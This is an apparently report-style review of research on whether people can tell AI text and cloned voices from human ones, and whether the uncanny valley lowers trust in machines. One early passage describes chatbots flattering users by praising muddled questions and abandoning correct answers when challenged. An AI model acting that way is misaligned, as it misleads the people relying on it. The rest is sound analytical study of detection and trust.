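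The five experienced readers read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about one. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for stock phrasing such as "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things. They also noticed an even, safe tone, quoted experts who all sounded alike, and vaguely optimistic endings. One reader had spotted that invented people tended to have the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of those by Anthropic's Claude.

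Chatbots are also known for agreeing too much. They may praise a muddled question or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. Someone who knows this habit can use it to recognise a chatbot, but other people may simply enjoy the agreement.

Readers can recognise AI text without feeling uneasy. One of the experienced readers, who had learned what machine prose looks like, responded to a concluding passage about a "beacon of hope" with "Hello, AI", then added, "Sometimes I feel sorry for AI".

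Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy, possibly because their participants had far less text to judge. The typical game contained eight short messages, while an article has several hundred words in which a model's habits can recur. Russell and colleagues also selected people who wrote and edited with the models, and merely asking a chatbot questions every day may not teach people to recognise the same signs.

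Learned signs also go out of date. One of the five experienced readers relied on a list of words typical of OpenAI's models. When the articles came from Claude, this reader caught fewer of them and falsely accused 30 percent of the human writers, up from none in the first round. Another took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. This reader's success rate dropped from 93 to 17 percent when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, which used both.

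Russell and colleagues then tried to remove the signs. They paid the readers for lists of clues, turned the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool anyone using it. The reader who trusted slang caught none of the AI articles. The others still caught most of them, and the majority vote was right every time, partly because the model had left new traces, such as giving people titles like "Dr." more often than journalists do. An instruction can therefore remove some habits and leave others. But the test used a model from 2024, and anyone can now give a newer model the shortened guide included in the paper.

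This only partly supports the fifth premise, that the signal fades. If text never felt eerie, it has no eeriness to lose. The signs that experienced readers use do fade, but unevenly, and they fade fastest when someone wants to hide them, as a swindler would. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes two raters who were fairly good at spotting AI answers in an online survey, and attributes much of their success to respondents not trying to disguise those answers.

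### Human writers taken for machines

People who judge by style can also mistake humans for AI. In Kishnani's experiment, 12 of the 20 people who chatted with a human thought they were talking to an AI. They mentioned irregular delays, a habit of asking questions without revealing anything personal, and formal words such as "albeit", which struck them as typical of AI or of English outside America. Someone who learned English in Nairobi or Delhi could therefore be mistaken for an AI just for writing correctly.

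Suppose AI wrote 10 of the 100 essays a teacher has to mark, and the teacher identifies AI text as accurately as Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers did with articles. The teacher would catch about 6 of the AI essays and wrongly suspect about 47 honest students. With the experienced readers' average rates, the teacher would catch 9 and wrongly suspect 3 or 4 honest students. Being wrongly suspected would still be serious for those students, and the teacher could not tell from the essays which of the suspected students were honest.

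When the experienced readers mistook human writing for AI text, it was often because of vocabulary, typically a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Such mistakes may become more common. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites research suggesting that human writing is starting to resemble the output of language models, and Godin believes this too.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews that accuse books about AI of being machine-written, but does not establish how many of the accusations are correct. Readers of such books often use language models themselves, so some reviewers may know the signs of AI text well. Others may be guessing, and a human author cannot easily prove them wrong.

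## Whether eeriness lowers trust

People often report less trust in a machine they find eerie. But almost all the evidence comes from pictures and videos of robots and animated characters, and the effect depends on who is looking and what the machine is for. In the largest experiment with a chatbot, making it more human-like had no measurable effect on how much money people entrusted to it.

### Fifty-three studies

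Alipour and colleagues searched for studies that measured both the uncanny valley and trust, or something close to it, such as credibility or willingness to use a machine. Of the 53 studies they kept, 41 tested whether the two were connected. They classed 17 of these as showing a direct effect of eeriness on trust, 24 as showing an effect that was indirect or held only under some conditions, and 10 as showing no effect. Ten studies are counted twice because they reported both direct and conditional effects. Of the other 12 studies, seven did not produce the eerie effect and five did not properly test the connection.

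About three-quarters of the studies that looked for a connection found one in some form. This supports the second premise, although Alipour and colleagues accepted each research team's own interpretation when they sorted the results. Direct effects were common when people rated how much they trusted a machine, and less common when they said what they would do.

| Outcome | Studies testing the link | Direct effect | Indirect or conditional | No effect |
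|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Related judgements, such as competence | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as buying or using again | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

These studies used different machines and different people, so the pattern is only suggestive. Uncanniness can protect users from manipulation only if their unease affects what they do, and there is less evidence that it does.

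Weisman and Peña (2021) came close to observing eeriness lower trust. They showed people a talking head with the viewer's own face. The double did not lower trust directly, but it made people uneasy, and people who felt more uneasy trusted AI-generated messages less. In a study by Stein and colleagues (2020), 134 participants found a virtual character eerier when it had a human-like body but was run by a simple algorithm, yet they were no less willing to deal with it again. They also thought the human-like characters were more useful.

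Whether eeriness lowers trust may depend on age, so any protection it offers may be weak for older people. When Tu and colleagues (2020) asked 255 people about robot faces, those under 60 had less trust in faces that were nearly human, but among people aged 60 to 87, trust rose as the faces looked more human. Diel and colleagues saw signs of a similar age difference with voices.

How much eeriness lowers trust also depends on the machine's job. Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 505 people pictures of humanoid robots and described each robot as either a tutor or a hotel clerk. The almost-human robot made people most uneasy and they trusted it less, but trust fell less when it was described as a tutor. A chatbot that explains a tax form or a diagnosis is more like the tutor than the clerk, so unease may lower trust less when people most depend on a machine's answers.

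The methods used in these studies are a poor match for conversations with AI. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only looked at pictures, watched videos or read transcripts. In 46, trust was measured only by what participants reported. None measured trust through behaviour in a real encounter. Seven recorded choices or actions, but five of those used still images or imaginary situations, and the other two, in which people played a game with a robot, measured how competent it seemed. Robots appeared in 25 studies and virtual characters in 21, while only two studies covered chatbots and two covered voices without a body. In one of the voice studies, Kühne and colleagues found no uncanny valley, so they could not show how one affects trust.

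Few studies use live encounters, and those that show people only a photograph miss how quickly first impressions can change. Paetzel and Castellano (2019) gave a robot a blended face that was meant to disturb people. Their 48 participants felt less discomfort after the robot introduced itself in a two-minute recording, and saw it as more competent after playing a guessing game with it. The discomfort was mild to begin with, so stronger unease might last longer.

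### Money entrusted to a robot's face

Researchers who want to observe trust instead of asking about it often use a trust game, which treats trust as the amount of financial risk someone will accept, as *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025) explains. Suppose a player starts with 100 points and sends x of them to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount, and the partner returns a share r of the tripled sum. The player ends up with

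100 − x + 3rx = 100 + (3r − 1)x

A player gains by sending points if the partner returns more than a third. A player who sends everything finishes with 150 points if the partner returns half, but with nothing if the partner keeps it all. How much a player sends therefore depends on how fairly they expect the partner to behave and how much they mind taking a risk.

The strongest evidence that the uncanny valley affects trust comes from *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2016), which used this trust game. Mathur and Reichling collected pictures of 80 real robots, from plainly mechanical to almost perfectly human, and had people rate how human each face looked. A separate group of 342 people rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with each robot, and their ratings formed a valley much like Mori's. In the trust game, players had imaginary money but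 could earn a real bonus by playing well, according to Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"*. Players sent less money as the robots became more human-looking, until the trend reversed and the most human-looking robots received the most.

Accounts differ on how firm this result was. Alipour and colleagues write that the dip in trust did not depend on the emotions in the faces, and that it recurred in faces the researchers had edited to vary only in human-likeness. But Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?* reports that the dip disappeared among unemotional faces, and that the edited faces produced a valley in liking but not the same valley in trust. Mathur told the magazine that trust was "more context-dependent" than liking, and Atlas of Science also describes the effect on trust as weaker and sensitive to emotion, so Discover's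 more cautious account is probably right. A later study with 182 faces, *Uncanny but not confusing*, found the valley in liking again, so dislike of almost-human faces seems a more dependable finding than distrust of them.

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues found a similar drop in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024). They generated five series of images running from machine to human, and chose the series with the deepest valley in pleasantness. When 730 people played the trust game with robots represented by these images, they generally sent more money to the more human-looking robots, but less to the uncanny one. On average, they sent every robot except the uncanny one more than half their money.

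The same people also played a game in which the robot could give nothing back, so any money they sent was a gift. They sent the uncanny robot less in this game as well, though the drop was smaller. Some of the drop in the trust game may therefore reflect less generosity towards an unpleasant partner rather than a belief that it would cheat.

Oudah and colleagues then told another 150 people either that a robot could plan its actions and control itself or that it could not. Players sent more to robots described as having these abilities, and changing which of two pictures accompanied the description made no detectable difference. The pictures were second from each end of the series, so probably neither was the uncanny one. The result suggests that a description of a machine can affect trust more than its appearance does, but an eerie face might have been harder to ignore.

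Players in the standard version of the game cannot talk to each other, so they may have almost nothing to go on but a face. Someone on the telephone or in a chat window can judge whether the words make sense. The drop in trust also depends on people liking almost-human faces less, and researchers have not found a comparable drop in liking for ordinary synthetic voices or chatbot text.

The game also tests only whether players trust a partner to share money. iCog's *trusting the uncanny valley* contrasts trusting a brother to repay a loan, which depends on his intentions, with trusting a ladder to hold, which depends only on its sturdiness. It objects that the players might have been treating the robots like ladders. Neither kind of trust is quite the same as believing what someone says. A person may expect a machine to keep the money and still accept its account of how a pension works.

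### A more human-like chatbot

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence about text. In two experiments, a total of 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew they were talking to a chatbot.

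In the first experiment, 1,100 people talked to the same chatbot for about four minutes, and 68 percent called it somewhat or completely human-like. When asked what had made it seem human or not, participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the answers, and the two human coders who checked it agreed only modestly. But coding errors can't explain why participants mentioned reply speed so much more often than consciousness, morality or a soul.

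Few people seem to have been put off by the chatbot. When asked whether they would prefer a more or less human-like chatbot in future, 76 percent chose more. People who found the chatbot eerily human would probably not have chosen this, although nobody asked them about eeriness directly.

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues turned the features people had noticed into two settings and tested every combination on 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The first setting was the chatbot's presentation. The human-like version had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, consistent style. The second setting was how sociable the chatbot was. The warm version showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up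 questions and adapted to the user's style, while the factual version kept to the task.

The table shows how much each combination raised the chatbot's average human-likeness score, on a five-point scale, compared with the machine-like, factual version.

| Presentation | Factual | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | baseline | +0.18 |
| Human-like | +0.20 | +0.39 |

Afterwards everyone played a trust game with the chatbot. Each person had 100 points, worth real money, and could send the chatbot any number of them. The researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost the same number of points to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

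A small or careless experiment can also fail to find a difference, so the researchers ran an equivalence test. They first set the smallest difference they would care about at 0.2 standard deviations, and the test ruled out a difference that large or larger, either for or against the human-like chatbot. A rough calculation from the number of participants puts the true difference between about −0.09 and +0.10 standard deviations, with 90 percent confidence. If the amounts people sent had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference would be at most about three points out of 100. A separate Bayesian analysis of each pair of versions found the results 12 to 35 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one.

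Human-likeness did make people send more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations for the most human-like chatbot. That chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, and each side may have encouraged the other. Even if trust stays the same, longer conversations give a manipulative chatbot more chances to find an argument that works.

These results are only indirect evidence about the protection argument, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied human-likeness and did not measure eeriness. According to that argument, people trust a human-like machine too much, and eeriness reduces that trust. In this experiment, people did not trust a more human-like machine more. Human-likeness may have raised trust while a slight eeriness lowered it, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly.

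An average close to zero can also result from groups reacting in opposite ways. Brazilians who talked to human-like versions reported more trust, were keener to use the chatbot again and were more likely to see it as a potential friend. Japanese participants scored lower on all three measures when the chatbot was presented as human-like but kept to factual conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this may be an uncanny valley effect, because people who are used to human-like machines expect more of them and notice when the friendliness is false. A mismatch could explain the reaction, since a chatbot that has a person's name and uses emojis but shows no interest in the user combines human and mechanical features.

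Both national results need more data. Each version had only about 100 users per country, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The differences in trust described for Brazil and Japan were in what users said, not in how many points they sent.

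The main result has limits. A chat about dinner gives people little reason to consider whether their partner is honest. The researchers warn that people might respond differently when they want medical advice or are in a crisis, and that voice could have stronger effects than text. Everyone also knew that the partner was an AI, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people mistake a machine for a person. Finally, the researchers told players that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points. This may have reduced the differences between chatbot styles, because it gave players a better reason for caution than any style did.

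Other research on text also suggests that eeriness has little effect on trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) found that people reported more trust in automation after using a chatbot than before, and it found no prominent sign of an uncanny valley. *CompanionSim* (2026) did find that some human-like behaviour backfires, as American participants reported less trust in chatbots that made claims about their relationship with the user. But these claims also made the chatbots seem less human-like, so participants may have trusted them less because the claims seemed presumptuous or false, not because the chatbots seemed almost human.

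### Competence as a rival explanation

Human-likeness may raise trust in another way, by making a machine seem more capable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues use this idea to explain their result. The human-like versions of their chatbot seemed more human but no more competent or intelligent, so people had no new reason to trust them. They conclude that human-likeness raises trust only when a machine also appears capable and seems to share the user's goals. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it because they did not vary the chatbot's competence.

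Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found a similar pattern in an emergency scenario. They showed 606 Dutch adults a video of a first responder getting information from a chatbot that used either human-like or machine-like language. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale in all six groups, regardless of the chatbot's language or what the researchers had told participants about its reliability. Participants who thought the chatbot was more intelligent did trust it more, but this is a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may rate it highly on both.

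Intelligence is only one of the human qualities people see in a machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish it from experience, which includes emotions and consciousness. A chatbot that talks about its feelings may seem to have more experience without seeming more intelligent. Researchers who treat human-likeness as a single quality can miss this difference, as can designers who add a friendly tone to win trust.

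Dai and MacDorman (2021), in a study that Alipour and colleagues review, compared eeriness and competence more directly. They gave 441 people a simulated consultation with a doctor who was either friendly or cold and who appeared as a real person or in one of several animated forms. Before the consultation, people found the 3D-animated doctor eerier than the cartoon or the real one. But eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed afterwards or on whether people intended to follow the advice. Friendliness made the doctor seem warmer and therefore more competent, and people were more willing to follow the advice of a doctor they thought competent. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the doctor's appearance.

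Appearing competent does not always help a human-like robot. Grazzini and colleagues (2023) found that stressing the competence of very human-like robots made customers more disappointed when the robots fell short of expectations. Liao and colleagues (2023) found that human-likeness made robots seem more competent but also more threatening, which made people less willing to accept them.

If perceived competence usually outweighs unease, eeriness protects people least against well-prepared manipulators. A caller who knows a customer's address and last three purchases can sound slightly unnatural and still seem to be from the bank. The trust game may not capture this effect because it measures whether people expect a partner to be fair, and being fair takes no expertise.

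### Saying and doing

In an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019), people took advice during a shared task, and the trust they reported did not match their behaviour. According to Alipour and colleagues, people tended to report more trust in an adviser that appeared more human, but how far they followed the advice depended on how good it was, not on whether the adviser appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a person. With only a questionnaire, researchers would have had reason to think that human-likeness made people more dependent on the machine. People could also report distrust and still comply, like the clerk who distrusts a caller and pays anyway.

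People asked about their trust afterwards may give whatever reason comes to mind, and their answer measures trust at only one moment, although it changes during a conversation. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure, because people can refuse advice they believe if they dislike being told what to do.

Everyday use of chatbots may involve less trust than either kind of study assumes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) draws on ethnographic research among people who had made conversational AI part of their daily lives. They often said that serious errors were no reason to use it less. They weighed what the tool let them do against the possible consequences of a mistake, rather than deciding whether it deserved trust. People who had given up on chatbots might describe things differently. But someone who thinks this way would change their behavior after an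 eerie reply only if it made the tool less useful or the consequences of a mistake worse.

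## Whether listeners can still tell AI voices from real ones

Listeners who hear a short recording of a stranger can barely distinguish the real voice from a good clone. They are better at detecting AI voices that don't imitate a specific person, but less so with the newest systems than with older ones. They also often mistake real people for machines. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people cannot reliably detect AI speech without help. The fifth premise of the protection argument, that the signal fades as systems improve, is therefore largely right for voices. But the experiments behind this conclusion measured detection, and people can recognise an artificial voice without finding it eerie.

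### Ability and suspicion

The measure d′, used above to compare readers of AI articles, comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each voice gives the listener an impression of how human it sounds. Real voices seem more human on average, but impressions vary, and some AI voices seem more human than some real ones. The listener sets a cut-off and answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds it.

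On this picture, d′ is the distance between the average impression of a real voice and that of an AI voice. Let H be the share of real voices that a listener calls human, and F the share of AI voices that the same listener calls human. Her response bias (c) is then

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z again converts a proportion into standard deviations. This is the distance between her cut-off and the point halfway between the two averages. A negative c means that she leans towards answering "human", and a positive c means that she leans towards "AI".

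Suppose a listener has a d′ of 1 and no bias. She accepts 69 percent of real voices as human, and 31 percent of AI ones. Then she reads about a voice fraud and raises her cut-off for accepting a voice as human by half a standard deviation. She now accepts only 16 percent of the AI voices, but also only half of the real ones. She is more suspicious, but her d′ is still 1, so she is no better at telling the two apart.

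Outside the laboratory, people probably lean towards assuming a voice is real. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) describes truth-default theory, which holds that people take what they see and hear as authentic until something makes them suspicious. An eerie voice might make them suspicious if it differs enough from a real one for them to notice.

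### Clones and generic voices

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of AI voice from ElevenLabs. They cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, and generated 40 generic voices with the same mix of accents and genders. In October 2024, 50 people in the UK heard the real speakers alongside the clones, and another 50 heard the same real recordings alongside the generic voices. Each clip was a single sentence.

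Listeners called 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices human. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, not reliably different from zero. Listeners spotted the generic voices much more easily, calling 41 percent of them human, compared with 81 percent of the real voices, for a d′ of 1.30. In both groups, listeners leaned towards answering "human".

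A third group of 50 listeners heard all three kinds of voice together, and again could hardly distinguish clones from real speakers (d′ = 0.13). Lavan and colleagues report that this group distinguished generic voices from real ones with a d′ of 2.93. But the group judged 39 percent of the generic voices and 72 percent of the real ones to be human, which implies a d′ of about 0.9, so the published figure is probably a mistake.

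The first two groups had also rated how trustworthy each voice sounded, before the researchers told them that any of the voices were artificial. The generic voices scored 57.9 out of 100 and the real ones 53.8. The clones also scored slightly higher than the real speakers, but that could be due to chance. These ratings count against the protection argument, because the generic voices were the ones that listeners could later pick out, and whatever gave them away had not made them sound less trustworthy.

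The result may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the clips. To avoid obvious flaws in either kind of voice, they chose human recordings without stumbles and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip. This editing may have made the real people sound less human. The human speakers were also young volunteers reading aloud, whereas companies use generic AI voices for advertisements and audiobooks, where sounding trustworthy matters.

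Ivory and colleagues played the same clones and real recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who did tell them apart better than chance. These participants had first heard labelled examples of both and practised with feedback. The clones therefore probably contain some faint clue that listeners can use after training, but people answering a phone call haven't had that training.

Listeners did somewhat better with less polished recordings. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs software to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each. They left in the breaths and background noise, and included answers to open questions as well as sentences read aloud. When 300 people judged the clips one at a time, they correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones.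 These averages imply a d′ of about 0.7, well above the 0.1 that Lavan and colleagues found, but listeners still mistook about four clones in ten for real voices.

Another 304 people heard two clips in a row and decided whether the same person was speaking. Barrington and colleagues did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips came from one real speaker, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener said "same" 83 percent of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was only 11 percent, so listeners were not saying "same" to everything.

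This second test is closer to impersonation fraud, where the victim first wonders who is calling. A clone that sounds slightly artificial may still sound like the right person, and someone who has recognised her brother's voice has little reason to ask whether it is real.

### A game played in 2021 and 2026

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online listening game from 2021 to find out how detection has changed. Players hear a clip that is equally likely to be real or fake, and may replay it before deciding which it is. The game then reveals the correct answer. The 2021 version had 472 players and used clips from 13 speech systems. The new version collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players and used clips from 138 systems.

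Listeners' accuracy on fake speech hardly changed, falling from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as they used to, but trust real recordings less.

The figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The accuracy rates imply that players in 2026 were more suspicious (c rose from 0.00 to 0.10) but worse at telling the two kinds of speech apart (d′ fell from about 1.21 to 0.92).

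Poorer discrimination accounts for an estimated 5 of the 8.6 points that players lost on real speech between 2021 and 2026, and greater suspicion accounts for the rest. If players had only grown more suspicious, their 2021 sensitivity (d′) implies that they would have caught about 80 percent of the fakes, more than before, but they caught 71.2 percent. If only their sensitivity had fallen, they would have been right about 68 percent of the time on both kinds of clip, but they accepted only 64.1 percent of real speech. The split is approximate because it treats all players and all speech systems as alike.

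Detection rates also varied widely between systems. Players caught 75 to 77 percent of the fakes from some older and some open designs, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services, which fraudsters can also buy. These services included ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, where Müller also works. Combined with the players' accuracy on real speech, the commercial figure implies a d′ of about 0.65, close to the result for Barrington and colleagues' clones.

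| Study and type of AI voice | Real voices accepted as human | AI voices accepted as human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic | 81% | 41% | 1.30 | −0.38 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 39% | 0.73 | −0.09 |
| Listening game in 2021, all systems | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Listening game in 2026, all systems | 64% | 29% | 0.92 | 0.10 |
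| Listening game in 2026, commercial systems | 64% | 39% | 0.65 | −0.04 |

Lavan and colleagues averaged d′ and c across individual listeners. The other values are calculated from the overall percentages, so small differences between rows mean little.

A more serious weakness of the comparison between 2021 and 2026 is that the clips were different. The new game had far more speech systems, and its real recordings came from different collections. Some of those recordings may sound odder than the ones from 2021. The players also chose to take part, and most were fairly young. In both years the game played clips from the more deceptive systems more often, so the figures somewhat understate how well people would do with a random selection of fakes.

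Listeners can judge the same real recording as less human depending on which fakes they hear with it. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real voices for every group. Listeners called 81 percent of those voices human when the fakes were generic, but only 62 percent when the fakes were clones. That gap is more than twice as large as the decline between 2021 and 2026, and a change in public attitudes can't explain it because the first two groups were tested on the same day. Players in the 2026 game may likewise have doubted real speakers because the fakes were good, rather than because they already trusted recordings less.

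People who cannot identify AI voices start to doubt real ones, and training can have the same effect. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of stories and told them whether each voice was human or AI. Afterwards the listeners were much more inclined to answer "AI", but their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. Two-thirds of the labelled stories used AI voices, so the listeners may just have learned that "AI" was more often correct.

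Players of the listening game improved a little, from 67 percent accuracy in their first five rounds to 71 percent among those who had played more than 15. Accuracy then levelled off. But players learned of each mistake immediately, whereas people who wrongly trust a caller may find out weeks later, and those who hang up on a real caller may never find out.

### When most callers are real

Half the clips in the game were fake. Most telephone calls are not, and this makes the same ear far less useful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calls come from AI voices, and that a woman judges all of them as the 2026 players judged their clips. She will suspect about 7 of the 10 fakes, along with about 355 of the 990 real callers. The odds that a caller she suspects is really a fake are

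(10 ÷ 990) × (0.712 ÷ 0.359) ≈ 0.02

or about 1 in 50. Before she listened, they were about 1 in 100. Her suspicion is worth something, since it doubles the odds, but it is wrong 98 percent of the time. With the accuracy of the 2021 players, she would have suspected the same 7 fakes and about 270 real callers.

It would be hard to keep suspecting a third of the people who ring her, so she would soon become less suspicious. Suppose she comes to doubt only 1 real caller in 100. With a d′ of 0.92, she will then notice just 8 percent of the fakes. Over her 1,000 calls, she will wrongly suspect about 10 real callers and catch perhaps one AI voice. At this level of sensitivity, no cut-off would let her catch most fakes without wrongly suspecting hundreds of real callers.

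Detection software has the same problem. Müller and Choong ran an automatic detector alongside the game, and it was right 94.5 percent of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake calls, it would flag about 9 of the 10 fakes and 54 real callers. Barrington and colleagues warn that any such tool must be extremely accurate, because relying on it could give people a false sense of security.

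How much false alarms matter depends on what people do next. Calling back on a known number takes a minute, but refusing to speak to a hospital, or to a son who has lost his phone and is using a stranger's, could do much more harm. Müller and Choong also worry about journalism and the courts, where recordings lose their value as evidence if people routinely doubt them, even if none are faked.

### Voices reading scam scripts

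Most listening tests use neutral sentences, but Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the openings of scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*. They wrote four scripts, including one from a supposed bank and one from a lottery, and had two men and two AI voices read them in calm and urgent tones. Twenty-two Americans judged the 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long.

Listeners answered correctly only 37.5 percent of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Someone who tossed a coin for three-quarters of the clips and answered "unsure" for the rest would also average 37.5 percent. The researchers estimated the listeners' sensitivity (d′) as close to zero, which fits guessing better. The listeners could not hear the difference between AI and real voices, and nothing suggests that they heard it but drew the wrong conclusion.

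With so few listeners and only four voices, the experiment can't show much about how well people detect AI callers in general. The reasons listeners gave are more useful. Many treated an "um", a pause or an audible breath as a sign of a real person, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these signs couldn't help listeners tell them apart. One listener thought an AI clip was "too genuine" to be artificial, and another judged a real man to be AI because he sounded "monotone and too flawless".

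For 5 of the 8 human clips, the most common answer was "AI". The two men speaking were recruited online and read from scripts that included every "uh", so they may well have sounded stilted. A real fraudster who has made the same call 200 times, or an honest call-centre employee, may sound smoother than either of them. But smoothness was one of the things that made listeners suspect a machine.

The listeners seldom realised how unreliable they were. Nearly half were very confident about at least five of their answers, and listeners were also confident about several clips that most of them got wrong. Ivory and colleagues found something similar in their larger group, whose confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices. People therefore can't use how confident they feel to decide which suspicions to check. Training in online security didn't seem to help much either. Participants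 who reported having had some still got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong.

One participant was certain that a voice was artificial because a bank would use an automated system for customer service, a reason unrelated to how the voice sounded. This shows a further limit of detection, because people expect some honest organisations to use machines, and a fraudster posing as such an organisation can sound like a machine without giving the fraud away.

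### Longer recordings, live calls and familiar voices

Short clips may make people look worse at detection than they are, because a voice that reads one sentence perfectly may sound artificial over several minutes. Developers' tests of their own systems have the same problem, because they almost always use short, isolated sentences, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). In some of those tests, listeners have rated synthetic speech as more natural than recorded human speech.

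Barrington and colleagues found that listeners were better at telling AI voices from real ones when the clips were longer or the speech was unscripted. In a small follow-up with 30 people and 25 new recordings, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted clips and 77 percent for unscripted ones. It reached 83 percent when a speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open questions to keep the conversation going.

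The advice is sensible, but the experiment involved no conversations. The clones repeated transcripts of what real people had said, and a voice may sound wrong when it repeats someone else's rambling answer word for word. An AI caller composes its own answers. A longer call also gives a dishonest caller more time to persuade.

There is some evidence that people in live conversation quickly notice that they are talking to an AI. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) describes conversations between people and AI agents with moving faces. Afterwards, 80.5 percent of participants said they had realised this within 10 seconds, and only 1 percent said they had never realised.

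Participants were probably worse at spotting the AI than these figures suggest. They were asked how long they had taken to realise that their partner was an AI, which gave away the answer, and few people like to admit that a machine fooled them. Two of the three most common clues, unnatural movement and facial expression, are missing from a telephone call. Still, 16 percent of the answers mentioned the tone or pattern of the voice, and nearly 7 percent mentioned delays and timing. The Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that an estate agent was an AI had only clues like these.

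Familiarity with a voice could also help listeners detect a clone. The listeners in these experiments all heard strangers or voices they had only just learned, but a fraudster who clones a voice usually wants to imitate somebody the victim knows. Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and robust memories of their partners' and friends' voices, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool the speaker's wife. She would also know if it used words her husband never uses, such as "darling". But if the voice sounded panicked and the line was bad, she might attribute anything odd to the emergency.

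The evidence on age is mixed. Lavan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which older adults were less sensitive to AI speech than younger ones and found it more natural. But Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. The 2026 game also showed no clear trend, although most of its players were too young for the results to tell us much about pensioners.

### A signal that never becomes a judgement

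The protection argument could survive poor detection if people sensed that something was wrong without being able to identify it. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to listen to 20 recordings and mark every passage that sounded artificial. Five recordings were real, five were synthetic, and ten mixed the two. Listeners marked only 8.3 percent of the speech in the fully synthetic recordings. Yet when they rated the voices on qualities such as how mechanical, expressive or clear they sounded, they scored the synthetic recordings about one and a half standard deviations below the real ones. Erscoi and Kinnunen infer that people distinguish the two implicitly even when they fail to do so explicitly. They warn that an attacker might still win over listeners who feel that something is "off" but do not act on it.

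If they are right, this weakens the protection argument, because listeners would feel uneasy without being protected. But the experiment does not show that listeners were unaware of what they knew. Agreeing that a voice "sounds mechanical" is a conscious and fairly direct judgement. The scoring method also partly explains the low figure of 8.3 percent. A listener who marked one suspicious word to indicate that the whole recording was fake was scored as detecting a fraction of a second and missing the rest. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the markers for each recording, all five synthetic recordings had enough to be classified as partly synthetic.

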